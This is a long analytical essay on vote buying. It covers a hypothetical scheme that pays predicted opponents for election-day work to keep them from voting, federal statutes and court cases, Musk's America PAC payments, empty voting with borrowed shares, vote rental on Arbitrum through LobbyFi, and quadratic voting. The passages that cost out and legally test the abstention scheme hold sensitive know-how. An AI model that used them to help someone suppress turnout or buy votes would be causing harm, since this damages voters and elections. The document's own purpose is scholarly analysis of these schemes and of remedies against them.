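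| Who signs, out of every 100 | Net votes gained | Cost per net vote | Cost of 538 net votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Bush voters | 100 | $200 | $107,600 |
| 90 Bush voters, 10 Gore voters | 80 | $250 | $134,600 |
| 63 Bush voters, 7 Gore voters, 30 non-voters | 56 | $357 | $192,200 |
| 45 Bush voters, 5 Gore voters, 50 non-voters | 40 | $500 | $269,000 |

Non-voters are a particular problem because they have more reason to accept the job. Someone who wasn't going to vote gives up only her time, while someone who planned to vote may also want to be paid for her vote. The offer therefore attracts people whose absence from the polls doesn't help the buyer. The buyer can use voting records to screen out people who never vote, but many people vote in some elections and skip others.

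A buyer who knew beforehand only that Florida's margin would be under one percentage point would have had to cover about 60,000 votes. With the mix of signers in the last row, that would have taken 150,000 contracts and $30 million. Some people could afford this: Michael Bloomberg spent more than $500 million on his failed campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. But nobody could recruit 150,000 litter pickers in secret, and once the scheme became public, Bush's campaign could have told its voters to take the money and vote anyway.

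Most of the $200 pays for the day's work, not for the vote. In the American prosecutions that Sønderholm and colleagues mention, buyers paid between $3 and $30 in cash or, in one case, a $45 welfare voucher and a six-pack. Disguising a bribe as a job could therefore make it several times as expensive.

The bidding procedure could raise the price further. If someone doesn't sign within 12 hours, the buyer sends a higher offer, and keeps raising it up to a fixed ceiling. The procedure is meant to find the lowest wage each person will accept, but anyone who expects a higher offer has a reason to wait for it. Suppose the first offer is $200 and goes up by $25 six times between Friday evening and Monday evening. If everyone waits for the final $350, a net vote in the last row of the table costs $875 instead of $500. Waiting is risky if the buyer might stop hiring early, so some people would still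 sign sooner.

The buyer also pays before election day and can't check the voting records until afterwards. Suing someone for $200 would usually cost more than it recovered, so the threat of a lawsuit depends on signers believing that the buyer would sue anyway, perhaps to make an example of a few of them.

### Two federal statutes

The scheme has to comply with two federal laws that cover different payments. One is 18 U.S.C. § 597, *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023). The other is 52 U.S.C. § 10307(c), in *Title 52—Voting and Elections*. Sønderholm and colleagues cite it by its old number, 42 U.S.C. § 1973i(c).

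| | § 597 | § 10307(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Paying someone to register | Not mentioned | Illegal |
| Paying someone to vote | Illegal | Illegal |
| Paying someone not to vote | Illegal | Not mentioned |
| Longest prison sentence | One year, or two if willful | Five years |
| Where it applies | Votes for federal candidates | Any election with a federal office on the ballot |

Both statutes punish the person who takes the money as well as the person who offers it. States have their own laws on vote buying, which Sønderholm and colleagues leave aside, so a contract that complied with both federal statutes could still be a crime under state law.

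### Would a court accept the contract?

Sønderholm and colleagues give three reasons to think that courts would uphold the contract. One is a comparison with Susan, an unemployed chef in Houston who plans to vote on election day. After early voting has closed, ExxonMobil offers her a job on an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and she leaves the day before the election. She can't vote, but no court would strike down her contract for that reason. Sønderholm and colleagues argue that the litter contract is similar, because in both cases an employer pays someone for lawful and useful work that prevents them from voting.

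The two employers pay for different reasons. ExxonMobil needs a chef and would have hired Susan in any other week, whatever her politics. The buyer would hire nobody if there were no election, and hires only people who seem likely to vote for the other side. Section 597 bans payments to withhold a vote, so a court would probably ask what the payment was for as well as what effect it had.

Another argument, that § 10307(c) doesn't cover payments for abstaining, is correct, but § 597 does cover them. The buyer therefore avoids a five-year sentence but can still be prosecuted.

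The strongest argument for the contract's legality compares it with an election festival, a party with free food and entertainment near a polling station. Festivals are legal and raise turnout, by one estimate adding about 44 votes per precinct at $48 per vote. An organiser can hold one in an area that strongly supports her own side. Section 597 treats paying people to vote the same as paying them not to vote. Sønderholm and colleagues argue that if spending money to raise turnout indirectly is legal, spending it to lower turnout indirectly should be legal too.

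The comparison shows that a partisan motive doesn't make spending illegal. But a festival must be open to everyone, and the organiser can't ask for proof of voting. Guests can eat and go home without voting. The buyer, however, checks on the litter pickers, who will usually break their contracts if they vote.

An event that admits only people who have voted would be a closer match. Elon Musk offered free admission to a speech on those terms in Pennsylvania in October 2024. The election law scholar Richard Hasen concluded on his Election Law Blog that this probably violated the federal ban on vote buying (Hasen 2024). Santa Cruz County Elections Department's *No Incentives* warns that even cookies or admission to an entertainment event can count as payment under § 10307(c).

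A jury could infer the buyer's purpose from the way the scheme works. The contracts go only to predicted opponents, the working hours match those of each signer's polling station, and the offers rise until voting starts. Sønderholm and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer wouldn't mind if a signer stayed home instead of picking up litter, as long as she didn't vote. If the buyer sued signers who skipped work and voted, but ignored those who only skipped work, that would be the prosecutors' best evidence of his purpose.

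Courts don't always look past the form of an offer, though. In *Naron v. Prestage* (1985), the Mississippi Supreme Court upheld a local candidate's right to hold a cash draw near a polling place. A helper asked people whether they had voted and told them to vote before entering, and 1,279 voters took part. The case concerned state law, but it shows that judges can accept a thinly disguised reward for voting. Prosecutors would also have to prove the buyer's purpose beyond reasonable doubt, and courts often resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. Even so, a conviction seems more likely than not if prosecutors obtain the buyer's instructions to the data company.

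The buyer could lose even if nobody brought charges. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts with an illegal purpose, so a signer who voted could argue that her wage was a bribe. If one signer won on that argument, the others would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

### Three ways to stop it

Sønderholm and colleagues propose reforms that would weaken the scheme without requiring a court to judge the buyer's motives.

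States could extend early voting and let people vote early without applying. The buyer would then have fewer opponents left to hire.

States could also give all workers the right to take time off to vote, so that a signer could vote without breaking her contract. Federal labour law doesn't limit an adult's daily hours, so the contract can cover the whole time the polls are open. As of 2020, nineteen states, including some swing states, gave workers no right to leave to vote. Seven others gave the right but let employers withhold pay for the time. The rule would also have to account for distance, because two hours off wouldn't help someone working three hours from home.

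Removing voting histories from the public lists would make it much harder to check who had voted. The buyer could send supervisors, but they would be expensive. The buyer could also require a tracking app, but a signer could pay someone to carry her phone around another county while she voted. Sønderholm and colleagues even consider ankle monitors, but many people would refuse to wear one or would demand a lot of money to do so.

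This reform would hinder campaigns, which use the records to decide whom to remind to vote, and researchers, who use them to study turnout. Selling the records only to campaigns, as New Hampshire does, wouldn't solve the problem, because a campaign could be running the scheme. Congress could instead extend § 10307(c) to cover payments for not voting. That wouldn't settle whether the litter contract is such a payment, but it would raise the maximum sentence from two years to five.

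### Musk's petition and the $1 million prizes

The closest real cases involve payments to likely supporters, not opponents. In October 2024, Musk was backing Trump for president through America PAC, a political action committee he had founded. The committee offered $47 to anyone who persuaded a registered voter in one of seven swing states to sign a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. It later raised the payment to $100 and, Fortune (2025) reports, also paid people for signing.

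Such a petition mostly attracts people who already lean towards Trump, so it helps a campaign find supporters to bring to the polls. Signers also provided their addresses and phone numbers. Loyola University Chicago's *$47 for the 47th Presidency* quotes the campaign finance lawyer Brendan Fischer, who thought the original offer was probably legal. It paid the person who referred a signer, not the voter who signed, and campaigns often pay for voter data. Hasen also considered it lawful because it didn't directly pay anyone to register or vote.

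On 19 October, Musk announced that the committee would also give $1 million to a randomly chosen signer every day until the election. Because signers had to be registered voters, some lawyers saw this as a payment for registering. In comments collected by the advocacy group End Citizens United, Adav Noti of the Campaign Legal Center said the giveaway violated federal law. The counterargument is that most signers were already registered and the money was for their signatures.

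Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, sued on different grounds, arguing that the prizes were an illegal lottery. The committee's lawyers replied that it hadn't chosen the winners by chance. On 4 November, Judge Angelo Foglietta let the prizes continue, according to AlterNet's *Judge rules Musk's America PAC can continue $1 million prizes*. The ruling was about lotteries, so it didn't settle whether the prizes were payments for registering. The committee gave 18 people a total of $18 million, according to a CNN report in Dawn.

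The defence created a new problem for Musk, because he had promised to choose the winners at random. Doing so would make the prizes look like a lottery, but otherwise his promise was false. Two petition signers from Arizona sued him and the committee in a Texas federal court, arguing that the false promise had led them to give up personal information. A magistrate judge ordered Musk to testify under oath in June 2026 (Stempel, *Elon Musk ordered to testify in election lottery cases*, 2026). On 18 August the district judge let the fraud claim in one of the cases proceed (CleanTechnica, *Famous US Automaker Faces The Music As Million-Dollar Vote Scheme Goes South*, 2026).

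Musk and the committee agreed in October to settle both cases (Levine, 2026, *Musk, America PAC Settle $1M Petition Giveaway Lawsuit*). They deny the allegations and haven't disclosed the terms. Musk no longer has to testify. A Michigan federal judge had dismissed a similar suit in June 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the giveaway injured them (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Beats Attorney's $1M PAC Giveaway Fraud Suit*).

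Other signers sued, saying the committee hadn't paid them in full. The plaintiffs in one case expected more than 100 people to join and estimated the total debt at over $5 million. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let most of the claims in two such cases go ahead, according to *Putative Class Claims Over America PAC Payments Again Largely Survive Dismissal* (Mealey's, 2026). The surviving claims include one that Musk is personally liable, according to *Musk Potentially Liable in Presidential Election Bounty Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

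In WHYY's *A Chester County man signed Elon Musk's $100 petition*, the law professor Claire Finkelstein said that Musk owed an unpaid signer $100 if their contract was legal, but that it might not have been, for several reasons. A buyer who sued a litter picker for voting would also have to defend the legality of the litter contract.

### A corrected offer in Wisconsin

Musk used the same method in Wisconsin's April 2025 Supreme Court election, in which he and groups he supported spent at least $20 million to help the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. America PAC offered voters $100 for signing a petition against "activist judges" or referring another signer. It also gave one signer $1 million and posted a video of him urging people to vote early for Schimel, PolitiFact reported.

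A few days before the election, Musk announced an event in Green Bay that would admit only people who had voted. He said he would hand out two $1 million cheques "in appreciation for you taking the time to vote". Less than a day later, he replaced the post with one saying that the event was for people who had signed the petition and that the money would go to people who would promote it. Wisconsin's attorney general tried to stop the payments, but the state courts refused, and Musk handed over the cheques. Schimel lost by 10 percentage points.

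The ballot included no federal office, so § 10307(c) didn't apply. In July 2026 the Wisconsin Elections Commission, which has three Democrats and three Republicans, voted 5–1 to refer the matter to prosecutors. It found probable cause that Musk's post had broken the state's election bribery law, according to *Elon Musk's $1 million offers to voters in Wisconsin election* (Bauer, 2026).

On 25 August the special prosecutor, Tim Gruenke, a Democrat, decided not to bring charges. ABC News' *Elon Musk won't face election bribery charges in Wisconsin, state prosecutor says* (2026) quotes his explanation that "nobody was paid anything of value for voting or promising to vote". He also thought a jury would not convict, because of Musk's intent and the corrected post. The Wisconsin Democracy Campaign's civil suit to bar Musk from offering cash payments in the state again was still pending in July.

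Gruenke's decision is somewhat encouraging for a buyer of abstentions, because it shows that careful wording can help. But he also relied on the fact that nobody received money for voting, whereas people under the litter contract would receive money and not vote. And a state prosecutor's decision doesn't bind any court.

### Paying non-voters to apologise

In October 2024 the company behind the card game Cards Against Humanity offered up to $100 to people who hadn't voted in 2020 if they apologised for not voting, made a plan to vote and posted an insult about Trump that the company had written. The largest payments were for people in the seven swing states. CBS News' *Cards Against Humanity offers to pay nonvoters to go to the polls* (2024) reports that the company checked people's details against voter data from a broker and didn't require proof that they went on to vote.

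The offer worked like a turnout payment, but the company's main legal protections were that it paid for the plan and the post rather than the vote, and that it didn't ask for proof of voting. The insult reduced the risk of paying Trump supporters, since few would have posted it under their own names. People could take the money and stay home, although having just made a plan to vote may have made them more likely to vote.

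The company pointed out that Trump had lost Georgia by about 12,000 votes in 2020, fewer than the number of non-voters it hoped to reach. By the time CBS News reported on the offer, 1,767 people across the country had apologised. Experts disagreed about whether the offer was legal, and the company had apparently ended it by 21 October, according to Votebeat (2024). Its political action committee reported spending $434,962 in the period that ended on 25 November (ProPublica's *Cards Against Humanity Pac POST-GENERAL Filings*), but that total doesn't show how much went to voters.

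## Votes rented without the property: borrowed shares and the Arbitrum token vote

US law forbids paying citizens for their votes, but anyone may buy votes in a company by buying its shares, most of which carry one vote each. Shareholders have a reason to vote for what is good for the company, because they lose money on their shares if it makes a bad decision. Someone who gets the votes without bearing that loss doesn't have that reason.

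Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and its shareholders vote on a contract that would earn a supplier $3,000 but cut the value of every share by $10. The supplier could buy 501 shares and approve the contract, but those shares would then lose $5,010, leaving the supplier $2,010 worse off. If the supplier borrows the 501 shares instead, the lenders bear the $5,010 loss and the supplier keeps the $3,000, minus a fee for the loan. Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, call this *empty voting* and argue that modern finance has made it easy for both outsiders and company insiders.

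### What a borrowed vote costs

Investors borrow shares mainly to sell them short, which means selling them now in the hope of buying them back for less. The borrower becomes the full owner for the length of the loan and gets the vote. The lender still gains or loses when the price moves, because the borrower must return the same number of shares. A borrower who keeps the shares therefore has the vote but no stake in the price.

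The loan can be very short. Only people who own shares on the *record date* may vote at the meeting, and in the United States in the late 1990s the meeting typically came 54 days later. A borrower could return the shares the day after the record date and still vote. In Britain the gap was at most 48 hours.

Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2007), in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, looked for this kind of borrowing in loans by a large US bank that held shares for other investors. They compared 6,764 record dates between November 1998 and October 1999 with the ten trading days on either side. On average, the bank was lending 0.22% of a company's shares on a normal day and 0.275% on the record date, a quarter more.

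Borrowing a share on the record date cost only an extra 0.0064% a year, or roughly 20 cents for a one-day loan of shares worth $1 million, and even that difference could be due to chance. The ordinary fee for such a loan was about $8. At that rate, the supplier would pay about 41 cents for 501 votes, though a real buyer could hardly borrow half a company's shares at the usual fee.

Christoffersen and colleagues think lenders give their votes away because they don't know how to use them and hope that better-informed shareholders do. US shareholders usually received the details of the proposals about three weeks after the record date, so lenders often didn't know what they were giving up. Lending for votes was more common at companies that were performing badly and, among those, when the vote was close. More lending also went with more support for shareholders' proposals and more opposition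 to management's. In Britain, lending was less common when an investors' association had warned that a proposal broke its standards, which makes sense if shareholders used the warning to decide how to vote.

This suggests that many borrowers were trying to improve the company, but the data don't show how any of them voted. A buyer who stood to gain elsewhere would also borrow more when the vote was close. Christoffersen and colleagues take another possible explanation for the zero price from earlier theory. If a buyer will probably get enough votes anyway, one more vote is worth nothing to anybody.

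The average also covers many uncontested votes. The estimated price of a vote was considerably higher for companies during a merger, but with only 166 priced cases it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) reports that share prices fall and trading surges when a share stops carrying the right to vote at the next meeting, especially if the vote is controversial. Contested votes therefore seem to have a price, even if the average vote doesn't.

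### Perry and the Mylan merger

In July 2004 the drug company Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals, another drug company, with Mylan shares. Perry Corp., a New York investment firm, already owned King shares. It sold short as many Mylan shares as it would receive for its King shares, so if the merger went through, it would earn the same amount whatever happened to Mylan's share price.

Mylan's own shareholders had to approve the deal, and the investor Carl Icahn bought 8.9% of the company to oppose it. Perry responded by buying Mylan votes. According to Latham & Watkins' *Merger Arbitrage, Beneficial Ownership Reporting and Proxy Contests* (2009), Perry bought about 5.6 million shares on the open market and another 21 million from two banks.

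Perry also signed contracts called total return swaps with the banks, covering the 21 million shares. Perry would pay the banks any gain in Mylan's share price, and the banks would pay Perry any loss. If the merger had cut the price by $1, Perry would have lost $21 million on these shares and received $21 million from the banks. The banks were safe too, because they had borrowed the shares before selling them to Perry. The risk stayed with the investors who had lent the shares to the banks. Perry now controlled nearly 10% of Mylan's votes, slightly more than Icahn.

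At the time, an investor who acquired more than 5% of a US company normally had to disclose it within ten days. Perry waited more than two months, claiming it had bought the shares in the ordinary course of business and could therefore report them later. The US market regulator, the SEC (2009), rejected this and fined Perry $150,000, which it paid without admitting or denying the findings. The offence was the late disclosure, although the SEC described Perry's hedging as "essentially buying votes", according to Latham & Watkins.

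Perry's votes did not save the merger. King announced that it had to correct its past earnings, the two companies couldn't agree on new terms, and they called off the deal in February 2005.

### How Delaware judges a bought vote

Delaware courts have examined in more detail when a shareholder may sell a vote. Their leading case concerned Texas International Airlines, which wanted to reorganise through a merger in 1980. Its largest shareholder, Jet Capital, could block the merger because it owned all the shares in a class whose approval was required. Jet Capital thought the merger was good for the airline but would have owed about $800,000 in tax if it went ahead. The airline lent Jet Capital $3,335,000 on favourable terms so that it could avoid the tax, and Jet Capital dropped its opposition.

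In *Schreiber v. Carney*, the judge, Hartnett (1982), found that this was vote buying but that vote buying isn't always illegal. A deal is void if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise the other shareholders. Even without that purpose, a court can cancel a deal if it is unfair, because such deals are easy to abuse. The airline's loan survived this challenge because most of the independent shareholders had approved it after full disclosure. Hartnett left open a separate claim that the loan wasted the airline's money.

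This remedy deals directly with the voting externality, because the people a bad purchase would harm get to vote on the purchase. It works for a public deal that the company proposes, but it would not have helped against Perry, whose deal was secret.

In 2010 Delaware's Supreme Court looked at who bore the risk. Donald Kurz was trying to take control of the board of a company called EMAK, and on the last weekend his side was 116,325 votes short. He paid a former employee, Peter Boutros, $225,000 for 150,000 shares, or $1.50 each. The market price was around $0.95, so Kurz paid about $82,500 extra. Boutros's votes could decide the result, and the lower court concluded that he must have known it. The premium illustrates the pivotal term of the reservation price, since a vote that costs nothing on an ordinary record date added more than half to the price of a share here.

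The Supreme Court's opinion, by Holland (2010), in *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz*, found no improper vote buying because Kurz had taken on the whole risk of the shares along with the votes, so he would lose money if he used the votes to harm the company. He still lost the case, because Boutros had agreed with EMAK not to transfer the shares, so the votes didn't count. By the same reasoning, Perry's 21 million votes would have been much harder to defend, since Perry had no stake in how Mylan performed.

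### Renting votes on Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, form a *DAO*, or decentralised autonomous organisation. They get one vote per token on how to spend Arbitrum's funds, who sits on its committees and how to change its software.

Token holders can delegate their votes to someone else while keeping the tokens, and can take the votes back at any time. This helps people who don't have time to study every proposal. It also lets a buyer use votes without the loans and swaps that Perry needed.

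Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, describe LobbyFi, a service that rents out delegated votes:

1. Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi in return for a share of its income.
2. LobbyFi combines the votes into a single block and decides which proposals to offer it for.
3. A buyer either pays a fixed price for the whole block or bids in an auction, in which supporters and opponents of a proposal compete.
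4. LobbyFi votes as the winner wants. If the bids in an auction are too low, it abstains.

LobbyFi has said that when someone clearly stands to gain from a proposal, it generally charges about 1% of the expected gain. At that price, renting the block of votes is profitable if it raises the chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

Many of the holders who delegate to LobbyFi would probably not have voted otherwise. Renting their votes therefore gives the buyer one net vote per token, as paying supporters to vote would, but these holders don't have to support the buyer's side.

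#### What 5 ETH bought

In spring 2025 the DAO elected three members of a new oversight committee. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ETH (Ethereum's currency), or about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes to support candidate Joseph Schiarizzi. Schiarizzi said he hadn't asked for the votes.

The buyer got roughly 1,900 votes per dollar. Each token was worth about 34 cents, so the buyer paid about 1/650 of what the tokens would have cost. LobbyFi had once sold 20.1 million votes for 0.0652 ETH, less than $150, or more than 130,000 votes per dollar. At the average rate that Christoffersen and colleagues found, borrowing $6.5 million worth of company shares for one day would have cost about $53.

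The fee was also small compared with what the token holders had at risk. Even if LobbyFi had passed all of it on to them, a decision that lowered the price of ARB by 0.16% would have cost them more than they earned. Together their votes made up over 9% of the total, so they were much more likely to affect the outcome than a single citizen's vote.

The purchase did not change who won. The table shows the top six candidates, using the official count in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* and assuming that all the rented votes went to Schiarizzi.

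| Candidate | Votes received (millions) | Votes without the purchase (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.59 | 54.59 |
| A.J. Warner | 50.21 | 50.21 |
| Frisson | 40.74 | 40.74 |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 | 7.01 |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 | 12.30 |
| Marc Zeller | 7.41 | 7.41 |

The rented votes moved Schiarizzi from sixth place to fourth, but he was still 14.43 million votes short of a seat. With five seats on the committee, he would have taken the last one from Zeller.

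The purchase could still have been a sensible gamble for someone who stood to earn the salary. CryptoSlate put the pay for a committee member at about 66 ETH over a year, including a possible bonus. A candidate who spent 5 ETH would break even if the votes raised the chance of winning by about 8 percentage points.

#### Why elections are the easiest target

In *DAO Discussion*, a forum thread that the Arbitrum Foundation opened after the election, the delegate JoJo argued that rented votes matter most when there are many candidates, because the other votes are spread out while a buyer can put the whole block behind one person. A major yes-or-no proposal attracts almost 200 million votes, so 19 million usually makes little difference.

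Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to push a harmful proposal through against opposition, and that vote-rental services and lenders together could supply about 75 million.

JoJo added that if 19 million votes did decide a proposal, it must already have been contentious. That is true but not very reassuring, because close votes are the ones in which a buyer can cheaply reverse the majority.

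### A security firm buys votes for itself

Later in 2025 the security firm blockful used LobbyFi in a more important election. Arbitrum's Security Council has twelve members, who can make emergency changes to the network and veto the DAO's proposals. An emergency change needs the approval of nine members, so any four can block it.

blockful was a candidate for the council and bought votes for itself. It announced this within minutes, promised to resign by default if it won, and said it wanted to show that the danger was real (blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*). It apparently paid 1.4 ETH, since a delegate mentioned that figure and blockful didn't dispute it. It didn't say how many votes this bought.

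The votes put blockful in line for a seat, but delegates with votes left to cast then pushed it out of the top six. Blockful lost and called this "the best possible outcome".

Some delegates praised the test, and one wanted blockful to keep the seat if it won. DZack23, who had worked on the council's software, objected that even a brief membership would have forced the council to change its list of members or work with only eleven for a while.

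Entropy, a firm that helps run the DAO's elections, was harsher. It accused blockful of creating the danger it now wanted to study, and said people might have thought someone had successfully attacked Arbitrum. blockful replied that it had warned both Entropy and the Foundation months earlier and had applied unsuccessfully to the DAO for a grant.

The test showed that delegates can defeat a purchase they know about if they have enough votes in reserve. Another delegate pointed out that a hostile buyer might give no warning, and the test doesn't show whether delegates would have noticed the purchase in time without one.

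blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth around $8.5 million. At the price hitmonlee.eth paid, renting that many votes would cost only about $15,500. LobbyFi had only about two thirds of that number in the spring, so what protected the council was mainly the shortage of votes for rent.

### Should Arbitrum ban vote rental?

Supporters of tighter rules worry that buyers can influence the DAO with nothing to lose. If rented votes decided an election, people would always wonder whether the best candidate had won. JoJo pointed out that a buyer might even support the weakest candidate to sabotage a project.

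Vote rental also gets around Arbitrum's rules. A candidate in the committee election could cast no more than a third of her own votes for herself, but the limit didn't apply to an anonymous friend with rented votes. Some delegates wanted to extend it to votes a candidate buys, but LobbyFi's software couldn't yet split its block of votes between candidates.

Most of the delegates who wrote in the thread opposed an outright ban, for several reasons:

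- Holders own their tokens and should be free to decide how to use the votes.
- LobbyFi operates in public. The governance team of Lampros DAO argued in *DAO Discussion* that this was how delegates found out who had bought votes and for whom.
- A ban would push sales into private deals that nobody could see.
- The underlying problem is that so many holders don't vote or delegate to anyone active.

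LobbyFi called Arbitrum's existing system a "7-party plutocracy". It also said it wouldn't sell votes on a proposal that might seriously endanger the DAO. That safeguard depends entirely on the judgement of one company, which earns money by selling votes.

Paying for votes can also help people with a good claim. In April 2022 a hacker stole $80 million from lending pools belonging to another organisation, Tribe DAO. Its members voted to repay the victims and then narrowly reversed the decision. Two victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had lost about $21 million between them. They offered token holders about 10 cents per token, over $9 million in total, to support repayment. In September 2022 Tribe DAO voted to repay everyone.

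Colebrander and Nave credit the payments with this result, though public anger over the reversal may have changed some votes too. This is one of the few cases in which a buyer seems to have overturned a decision. The price per vote was about 200 times what hitmonlee.eth paid, as one might expect in a close contest over a large sum.

#### Other remedies

Several delegates suggested paying holders who delegate to active members of the DAO, so that fewer would turn to LobbyFi. This might work because LobbyFi's payments are small. If LobbyFi rented out a holder's votes ten times a year at the price in the committee election, the holder would earn at most about 1.5% of the tokens' value. But holders could collect the reward and still sell their votes unless the scheme controlled who received the delegation.

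The delegate group WinVerse proposed limiting the votes any voter could give to one candidate (*DAO Discussion*). It suggested a limit of 10 million for an election like this one, with any excess going to the voter's other choices. If there had been five seats, that limit would have been too high to matter. Schiarizzi was only about 400,000 votes behind Zeller without the purchase, so 10 million rented votes would still have been more than enough to close the gap. A limit low enough to stop this would also restrict large holders who had bought their tokens and wanted to vote for a single candidate.

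### A second vote when purchased votes decide

Arbitrum's gaming investment fund, AGV, adopted a narrower rule for the election of its 2026 council. It took no position on whether people should use vote-buying services. Instead, it asked whether a candidate would have won without the purchased votes:

- If so, the result stands.
- If not, the whole DAO votes on whether to confirm the candidate. If it refuses, the seat goes to the next eligible candidate.

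The rule applies regardless of who bought the votes or why, so nobody has to prove what an anonymous buyer intended. Schiarizzi's result would have stood under this rule because he lost, but in a five-seat election he would have faced a second vote. The remedy resembles the one in *Schreiber v. Carney*, since the other voters can approve or reject the outcome once they know about the payment.

The second vote is also harder to buy because it is a yes-or-no question, so opponents no longer have to divide their votes between rival candidates. But the rule doesn't exclude purchased votes from the second round, and it covers only votes from vote-buying services, so a buyer who paid token holders privately would avoid it.

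Arbitrum DAO's AGV held the election from 27 November to 4 December 2025 and reminded delegates of the rule. The DAO still hadn't banned candidates from voting for themselves.

The Security Council held its next election from 12 April to 3 May 2026. Votes counted in full only if cast during the first seven days, according to *March 2026 Security Council Election* (2026). This makes buying votes at the last minute less effective, but it also reduces the voting power of delegates who wait so they can respond to such a purchase.

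Michael Lewellen came first with 25.19 million weighted votes (BeInCrypto, *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election*, 2026). The block that LobbyFi rented out a year earlier was more than three quarters as large, so a similar purchase could still have had a large effect. DZack23, who had criticised blockful's test, won one of the six seats.

By then the council had also shown its power by freezing 30,765.67 ETH after a theft from another service, and in May 2026 the token holders were voting on whether to release the money to help the victims (*19 May, 2026* (2026)).

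### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

A ban could stop LobbyFi from selling votes openly, but it couldn't stop token holders from making private agreements. Such agreements normally require trust, because the seller might take the money and vote the other way, or the buyer might refuse to pay after the vote.

A *dark DAO* is a hidden group that pools votes, and its members can rely on software instead of trust. Broadly, holders give a program limited control over their votes. The program runs on protected hardware that hides its workings even from the machine's operator. It casts the votes as the buyer wishes and pays the holders, while everyone else sees only ordinary votes from separate accounts.

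People have discussed dark DAOs since 2018, and researchers at Cornell Tech and the blockchain research group IC3 have built working prototypes, according to Colebrander and Nave. Colebrander and Nave found no sign of a dark DAO in Arbitrum, such as unexplained build-ups of tokens or accounts that always voted together. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a successful one would be designed to leave no such signs.

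The DAO can't cancel purchased votes if it can't tell which ones they are. Rules based on disclosure, including AGV's second vote, have the same weakness. Company regulators can demand records from banks and brokers, as they could with Perry, but an Arbitrum account may belong to anyone. JoJo asked who would investigate the buyers, who would check the findings and who would decide on a penalty.

A ban might still reduce vote buying. LobbyFi could attract passive holders because it advertised openly, and a service operating in secret would probably find it harder to recruit them or win their trust. But the buyers with the most to gain would be the most likely to continue, and delegates would no longer see their purchases in time to vote against them. Some cryptographic voting systems therefore try to prevent voters from proving how they voted, so that a buyer can't check whether they voted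 as agreed.

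## Two designs against vote buying: quadratic prices and decoy ballots

A voting system can try to make vote buying unprofitable instead of banning it. Quadratic voting lets people buy votes openly from a public clearing house, but the price rises so steeply that nobody can cheaply buy a majority alone. Decoy ballots flood the illegal market with worthless votes. In theory, a clever buyer can get around both designs.

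### Why charge the square?

Under quadratic voting, a person who casts one vote pays $1, two votes cost $4 and three cost $9. The clearing house later returns all the money to the voters in equal shares. The first vote costs $1, the second adds $3 and the third adds $5, so each extra vote costs $2 more than the one before. A voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. If she can buy fractions of a vote, she stops at

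**votes bought = (chance that one more vote is pivotal × stake) ÷ 2**

Under quadratic pricing, if everyone thinks an extra vote is equally likely to decide the outcome, someone with twice the stake buys twice as many votes, and the side with the larger total stake wins. At a flat price of $1 per vote, by contrast, someone who valued each vote at $1.50 would keep buying, while someone who valued it at 90 cents would buy none.

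In *Voting Squared* (2015), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl give an example in which thirty people vote on a project and each thinks an extra vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the result.

| Voters | Effect of the project on each | Votes each buys | Each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 like Anne | gains $1,600 | 8 for | $64 |
| 10 like Bruce | loses $800 | 4 against | $16 |
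| 10 like Carla | loses $400 | 2 against | $4 |

The project passes by 80 votes to 60, and everyone gets $28 back. Majority rule would have rejected it by 20 to 10, although the supporters gain $16,000 and the opponents lose only $12,000.

Steven Lalley and Weyl show in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) that voters don't all have the same chance of being pivotal, but that quadratic voting still approaches the efficient result as the electorate grows. Weyl's *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015) explains why. When one side is clearly ahead, most people buy only a tiny fraction of a vote, so a single extremist could afford to buy as many votes as everyone else combined. Only someone with an enormous stake would find this worthwhile, and the chance that such a person exists shrinks as the electorate grows.

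Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, are less confident. Suppose taxpayers think an extra vote has a 2 in a million chance of deciding the result, while the people who would benefit from a project think it is 1 in a million. The taxpayers then buy twice as many votes for each dollar at stake, and can defeat a project worth almost twice its cost. Organised groups could create such differences by telling their members that the race is close.

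### When some voters are richer

Quadratic voting measures how much voters have at stake by how much they will pay. A rich voter therefore counts for more than a poor one who cares just as much, as in an open vote market, and the side with the larger measured total may just be richer.

Posner and Weyl reply that the rich often disagree with one another, and that the money they spend on votes goes back to everyone. They also argue that the rich couldn't use the system simply to take money from the poor. Suppose a law would take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the richest 1%. In a group of 100, the one winner would pay at most $49, which buys seven votes. The fifty losers could defeat the law by each spending 25 cents on half a vote.

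They reply that under quadratic pricing, a rich person would have to pay more than $1 million to outvote 1,000 poor people spending $1 each.

They also offer a version without money that gives everyone the same number of credits to spend on several decisions. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but it works only if people have more than one decision to spend credits on. With a single yes-or-no question, everyone would spend all their credits on it, and the result would be the same as under majority rule.

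### A hundred helpers

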